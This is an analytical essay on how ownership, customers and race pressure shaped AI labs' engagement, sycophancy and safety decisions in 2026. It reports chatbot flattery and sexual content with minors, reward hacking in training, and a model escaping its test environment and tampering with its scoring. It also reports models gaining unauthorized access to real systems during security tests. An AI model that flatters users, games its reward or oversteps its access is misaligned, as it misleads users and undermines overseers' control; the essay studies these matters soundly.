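In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for them. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that this proves the company can remove harmful features and chooses to keep them for adults. OpenAI could reasonably reply that adults should have more choice about a feature that many enjoy without harm. But OpenAI shows these teenagers no ads, so the restriction also covers the users whose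 engagement is worth least to advertisers.

### Anthropic's pledge and its sycophancy figures

In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. In *Claude is a space to think*, it argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to get people to talk longer and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic says it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It did not rule out revisiting the decision, but promised to explain its reasons if it ever needed to.

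Anthropic promoted the pledge with Super Bowl commercials, and Altman called the company "dishonest." According to AIChief, he said that Anthropic made an expensive product for "rich people" and that OpenAI was committed to free access. This is a serious argument for a nonprofit owner, because people who can't afford a subscription also benefit from AI. It justifies some way of paying for free use, but not measuring success by how often people come back.

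Anthropic has also measured how often Claude flatters people. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. A Claude model rated whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

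| Type of conversation | Share with sycophantic behavior |
| --- | --- |
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushes back | 18% |
| User doesn't push back | 9% |

Relationship questions made up 12% of the sample but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

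Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users had pushed back, and used them to train its next models. To test the result, it had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate fell in other areas too. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused all of the improvement.

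The developer reported these figures about its own product and used one of its own models to do the grading. The figures also can't show whether Claude flatters people less than ChatGPT or Grok does. OpenAI's published figures measure other things, such as a 65% fall in GPT-5 responses that broke its guidelines on mental health. An outside comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns in long conversations. But both models came from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show how developers compare. To rank developers fairly, researchers would have to give every company's models the same conversations and have someone independent grade the responses.

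The study shows that Anthropic looked for a problem users might never have complained about and trained against it, but not that the trust was responsible. Anthropic developed its first sycophancy test years before the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, so the interest probably came from its founders and researchers.

### Grok, Meta and Character.AI

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are better protected from their shareholders than OpenAI's directors are, and they have no charity or trust above them. They are the clearest case of insulation without restraint, because voting control gives an owner discretion but doesn't commit the owner to any particular purpose.

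SpaceX's chatbot, Grok, has a "Spicy" mode for making images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. Gadinis notes that the company's prospectus describes them as a way to give users more flexibility and control, and argues that a less constrained chatbot is more engaging and therefore sells more advertising. People have also used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

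OpenAI considered a similar product but dropped it after staff, advisers and investors objected. Musk could overrule all three groups at SpaceX, though it isn't publicly known whether any of them tried to stop him. SpaceX's AI division also earns revenue by leasing computing capacity, so the company might have been able to afford a tamer Grok. Grok's design may therefore reflect what Musk wants from a chatbot more than commercial pressure.

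Meta has more to gain from engagement because it earns nearly all of its money from advertising. In spring 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbot had been sexually explicit with underage users. Days later, TechCrunch tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17 and asked it to "talk dirty." Dominic Preston reports that ChatGPT refused only once, and that OpenAI blamed a bug and said it was working on a fix. Both chatbots failed to protect minors in the same way, although a founder controlled Meta and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI.

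Character.AI, which let people talk to invented companions, was an uninsulated company in the same market. Venture capital funded it, and conversation was its whole product, so it couldn't easily give up engagement. Families sued it over the deaths of minors who had used it, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The bankruptcy doesn't prove that offering harmful companions is bad for business, since a small company competing with ChatGPT and Meta could have failed anyway.

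### Who owns the company and who pays it

The five companies' conduct seems to follow their customers at least as closely as their ownership.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who pays | How it handled engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Directors whom a nonprofit appoints | Subscribers, businesses and, since February 2026, advertisers | Released HH despite testers' doubts, then withdrew it; set a daily-user target; shelved erotica |
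| Anthropic | A trust and the co-founders | Mostly businesses | Pledged not to carry ads; measured sycophancy and trained against it |
| Meta | Its founder | Advertisers | Chatbot was sexually explicit with minors |
| SpaceX | Its founder | Customers for computing, advertisers, subscribers | Offered "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes |
| Character.AI, before its bankruptcy | Its founders and venture investors | Mostly consumers | Built its business on companions |

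Two comparisons in the table favor the customer explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit investors' power over the board, but OpenAI, which has far more consumers, set a target for daily users. Meta and Character.AI had very different owners, but both needed people to keep using their products, and both faced serious complaints about how their chatbots treated minors. The pattern is suggestive at best, because the table covers only five companies, which also differ in size, leadership and age.

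Advertising alone can't explain it, because OpenAI released HH more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads. OpenAI's consumer revenue then came from subscriptions, which also give a company reason to build a product that people come back to. In a 2025 post on what it optimizes, OpenAI said that people whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and will "subscribe for the long haul." Selling to consumers therefore seems to matter more than selling to advertisers.

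Selling to businesses doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic sells mostly to companies, yet Claude flattered people in a quarter of its conversations about relationships. A bank that uses Claude to review contracts is unlikely to notice or care about that flattery. Still, any work to make Claude more candid for business customers may also help people who ask it about relationships.

Anthropic's leaders could have put ads in Claude but pledged not to, and defenders of insulated ownership can cite this as evidence that owners choose where their revenue comes from. But the pledge has probably cost the company little so far. Even if Anthropic could sell as many ads as OpenAI did around Cyber Monday, they would add only about 4% to its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would probably sell far fewer, because Claude has a much smaller free audience. A company without insulated ownership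 might well have made the same pledge if it wanted banks to trust it.

A better test will come if Anthropic's business sales stall while it still has computing bills to pay. If its directors kept Claude free of ads then, they would be giving up money the company needed.

OpenAI came to earn its revenue from consumers partly by accident, when ChatGPT, released as a research preview, grew into an enormous business. Its later choices were more deliberate. Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the company hired her in May 2025 to run its applications, according to Digiday. Hiring someone with that background suggests that keeping ChatGPT free of ads was not a priority for the directors.

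Ownership therefore probably has its largest effect when a company decides what business to be in and whom to hire to run it. Those decisions settle much of what counts as success before a product team compares two versions of a chatbot.

### Users who complained and users who wanted GPT-4o back

In April 2025, users corrected OpenAI faster than its owners did. They began complaining as soon as the HH model came out, and the company decided within two days to withdraw it. Users could prompt such a quick response because the model's flattery was blatant enough to post as a joke. Georgetown Law warns that subtler sycophancy would be harder to detect. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while those in the A/B test had liked the same model.

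Four months later, users objected to losing a more agreeable model. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable," and immediately cut off access to the old model. Platformer describes a huge backlash. Some people said they had lost a friend, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October he announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and ChatGPT's users could again choose a friendlier personality.

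Many of these users had good reasons to prefer a warm chatbot, and OpenAI had removed a model they paid for without warning them. A company can make a chatbot kinder without making it dishonest. But the users' complaints gave OpenAI a commercial reason to bring back a model it knew had been too agreeable, and a board that cared about honesty would have had to disappoint some of the company's most loyal customers.

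OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and this time it went ahead despite protests. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. By March, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI had told investors that such cases were among the main risks to its business. Keeping the model had become a legal risk, and losing its remaining users would barely have reduced ChatGPT's daily user count.

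## Release and safety decisions under race pressure

A lab that feels it must keep up with its rivals can start to treat being first as a target, as a product team can with the number of daily users. Safety work that delays a model is then an obvious thing to cut. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on what they would do if rivals were less careful about safety, and in 2026 both had to decide how much to slow down.

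### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. When updating it that April, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

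The clause makes sense if only the added danger matters. When anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a careless rival's model, a second model offering the same help may do little extra damage. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose four labs have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a similar model whose safeguards rate 3. Each of the four could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fifth, and criminals would have five weakly protected models to use instead of one. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the update.

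Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause if safety measures couldn't keep up. PC Gamer quotes the original 2023 text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered deployment as well as development. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

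Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

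Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what competitors do. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
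| All close competitors can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and some competitors are careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Race pressure is strongest in the last situation, where the promises are weakest. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team also takes less care as its lead shrinks.

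Anthropic's board approves changes to this policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Semafor reports that a board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast." Insulated directors are free to pause, but the old pledge would have obliged them to. Dropping that obligation makes a race harder to slow, because a rival that would slow down if it were sure Anthropic would too now has less assurance. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers saw a broken commitment and now expected nothing that would "much interfere with business plans."

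Anthropic dropped the pledge before events forced it to. In July 2026 it still wrote that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen." Withdrawing a promise in advance is arguably more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but Anthropic did so before any rival had shown the promise to be unworkable.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

Within weeks of that change, Anthropic held back a model anyway. It first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Mythos-class models became generally available only in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei on the effect of the delay: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

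Amodei was defending Anthropic against a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. The speed at which others caught up gives his claim some independent support. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Mythos-class models first existed, and Anthropic had kept them off the general market for four of those months. The delay therefore used up roughly half of the lead on this one skill.

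The wait ended when Anthropic had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited hacking. The public got a version with these safeguards, Claude Fable 5, while selected partners could use Mythos 5 without them. After the launch, the Fable and Mythos models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On June 26, Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the United States was letting some companies have Mythos. Because this second interruption ended at least partly at the government's discretion, only the earlier wait is evidence of Anthropic's own restraint.

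The trustees' part in that wait is hard to establish. Amodei presented the wait as one of nine costly decisions by the company. On April 29 Anthropic changed its scaling policy to give the trustees regular briefings, the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers. These rights should help the trustees question a later release, but don't let them veto it.

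Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow the race. Anthropic gave up sales, but it could still use its strongest models internally, including to develop the next ones. DeepSeek reportedly sought outside money because Mythos alarmed it, so a model can intensify competition even when few outsiders can use it.

### When training moves faster than the checks

Race pressure can also lead to metric optimization during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments, each consisting of a task and a system that scores the model's answers. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

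Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and was piling on caveats to game a reward for honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

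That month Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Both decisions took effort away from new products during a close race, and the company made them before the public incidents of that summer. In its account, Anthropic does not connect either decision to the trust.

The checks still sometimes failed. Human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company thinks flaws in training were partly responsible, as were badly configured tests.

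Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 environments with known flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for gaming its scores can make it reckless in other ways, but it doesn't show how much such training contributed to the real incidents. A lab increases this risk when it adds training environments faster than it can check them.

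### The pauses of August 2026

Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face, stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites, as a further reason, early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

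OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. But the pause doesn't seem to have made OpenAI fall behind its competitors. By late October, Mowshowitz was calling Astra impressive and citing it as one reason for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

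The timing probably helped, because both companies slowed some of their training in the same summer and neither gave the other much of a head start. They didn't need a formal agreement, because similar accidents had frightened both of them. Neither company mentioned its foundation or trust when it explained its pause. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have had a role, since it had delayed models before.

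In late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. It quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." Gizmodo was more skeptical, and suggested that companies could look like champions of safety by calling for coordination, even if they took little initiative themselves.

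### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

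Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, so the delay is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses in August. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead.

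Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, but the directors didn't need protection from a shareholder revolt that day. The company had also just raised far more money than it needed for the next year. That surplus is at least as good an explanation as voting control for why Anthropic could wait.

Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model this way. The difference between the wait Anthropic will try alone and the one Amodei wants for everyone gives a rough idea of how much race pressure the company's leaders feel, although the 14-day wait is only a trial and could get longer.

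### Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence

The Chinese developer Moonshot has no foundation or trust with a mission to protect, but it also gave up some performance for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

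Moonshot later let anyone download the model. Users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a developer that releases models this way has good reason to leave dangerous material out of the training. Leaving it out also lost Moonshot fairly little business, because few paying customers want a chatbot that is slightly better at breaking into computers. Slowing down a whole model would lose much more. Still, Moonshot's decision shows that a developer can accept a lower score without an insulated owner telling it to.

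Safe Superintelligence is closer to a pure case of race pressure because it began with no product to sell. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In their launch statement, they promised that the company's work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures." The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

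Rivals could still try to hire away the company's staff. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company and, after Sutskever refused, moved to hire Gross, its chief executive at the time. Gross left later that month. Sutskever kept the company independent but began to reconsider its plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that staying out of the market spared the company difficult trade-offs, but that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does and prepare.

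That reason for releasing products has nothing to do with investors or revenue. It may be a good one, since people learn about a model's faults by using it. But a lab with patient owners and no customers can also use it to persuade itself to enter the market. Safe Superintelligence had released no models by then, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its freedom from customers had made it more careful.

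### Proposals for joint limits

By late 2026 many people inside the leading labs wanted limits that would apply to everyone. Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed to one and someone could enforce it. It had filed confidentially to go public days earlier. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing," meaning advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

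Safety worries inside the companies seem to be much more than marketing. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

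Six days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

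perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it has fallen steadily as developers have trained larger models on more text.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at coding or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

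If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to slow the race would become one more metric for labs to optimize. It would also encourage the kind of training in which Anthropic found reward hacking. A broader set of tests would be harder to game, but it would give competitors more to argue about. The companies also need permission to cooperate, since agreements between rivals to hold back products can break antitrust law. This may be why Anthropic asked for a mechanism that is "lawful" as well as verifiable and effective.

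### How much choice the race leaves

Lab leaders say that ownership can't solve this problem. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. On this view, a trust or foundation can choose careful directors, but their lab still faces the same rivals as any other. If it stops for long, a less careful lab takes its customers, researchers and influence.

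Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Labs that slowed down alone did so for weeks or a few months, and Anthropic's most ambitious proposals all depend on others joining in. But Anthropic slowed down alone about a month after the prospectus. It had also held Mythos back for four months and still completed the largest stock market listing on record. These companies evidently had more room to wait than their policies suggest, though nobody knows how much more.

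Critics think the labs' leaders use the race as an excuse. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." A lab that says competition leaves it no choice also puts competitive pressure on its rivals.

Much depends on whether a careful lab has to lead the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top," in which a successful lab adopts good safety practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,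 Mowshowitz (2026) uses this point to argue that if Anthropic can improve the industry's standards from second place, it doesn't need to keep pushing the frontier forward to do so.

Amodei's other arguments don't fully answer this. He says that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and delay great benefits. Those are reasons for labs in democratic countries not to all stop, but they don't show that any particular American lab must keep up with the others. A stronger reply is that a lab in second place would earn less, lose researchers and struggle to pay for computing. Anthropic also has computing contracts that could ruin it if it fell behind. But its leaders signed those contracts because they expected to stay at the frontier, and more cautious directors could have signed smaller ones.

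The race therefore limits how long an insulated lab can wait once it has built its business around leading, but it doesn't force the lab to build that kind of business. Anthropic's trustees could elect directors who would accept second place. Outside shareholders couldn't stop them, though the founders and employees might.
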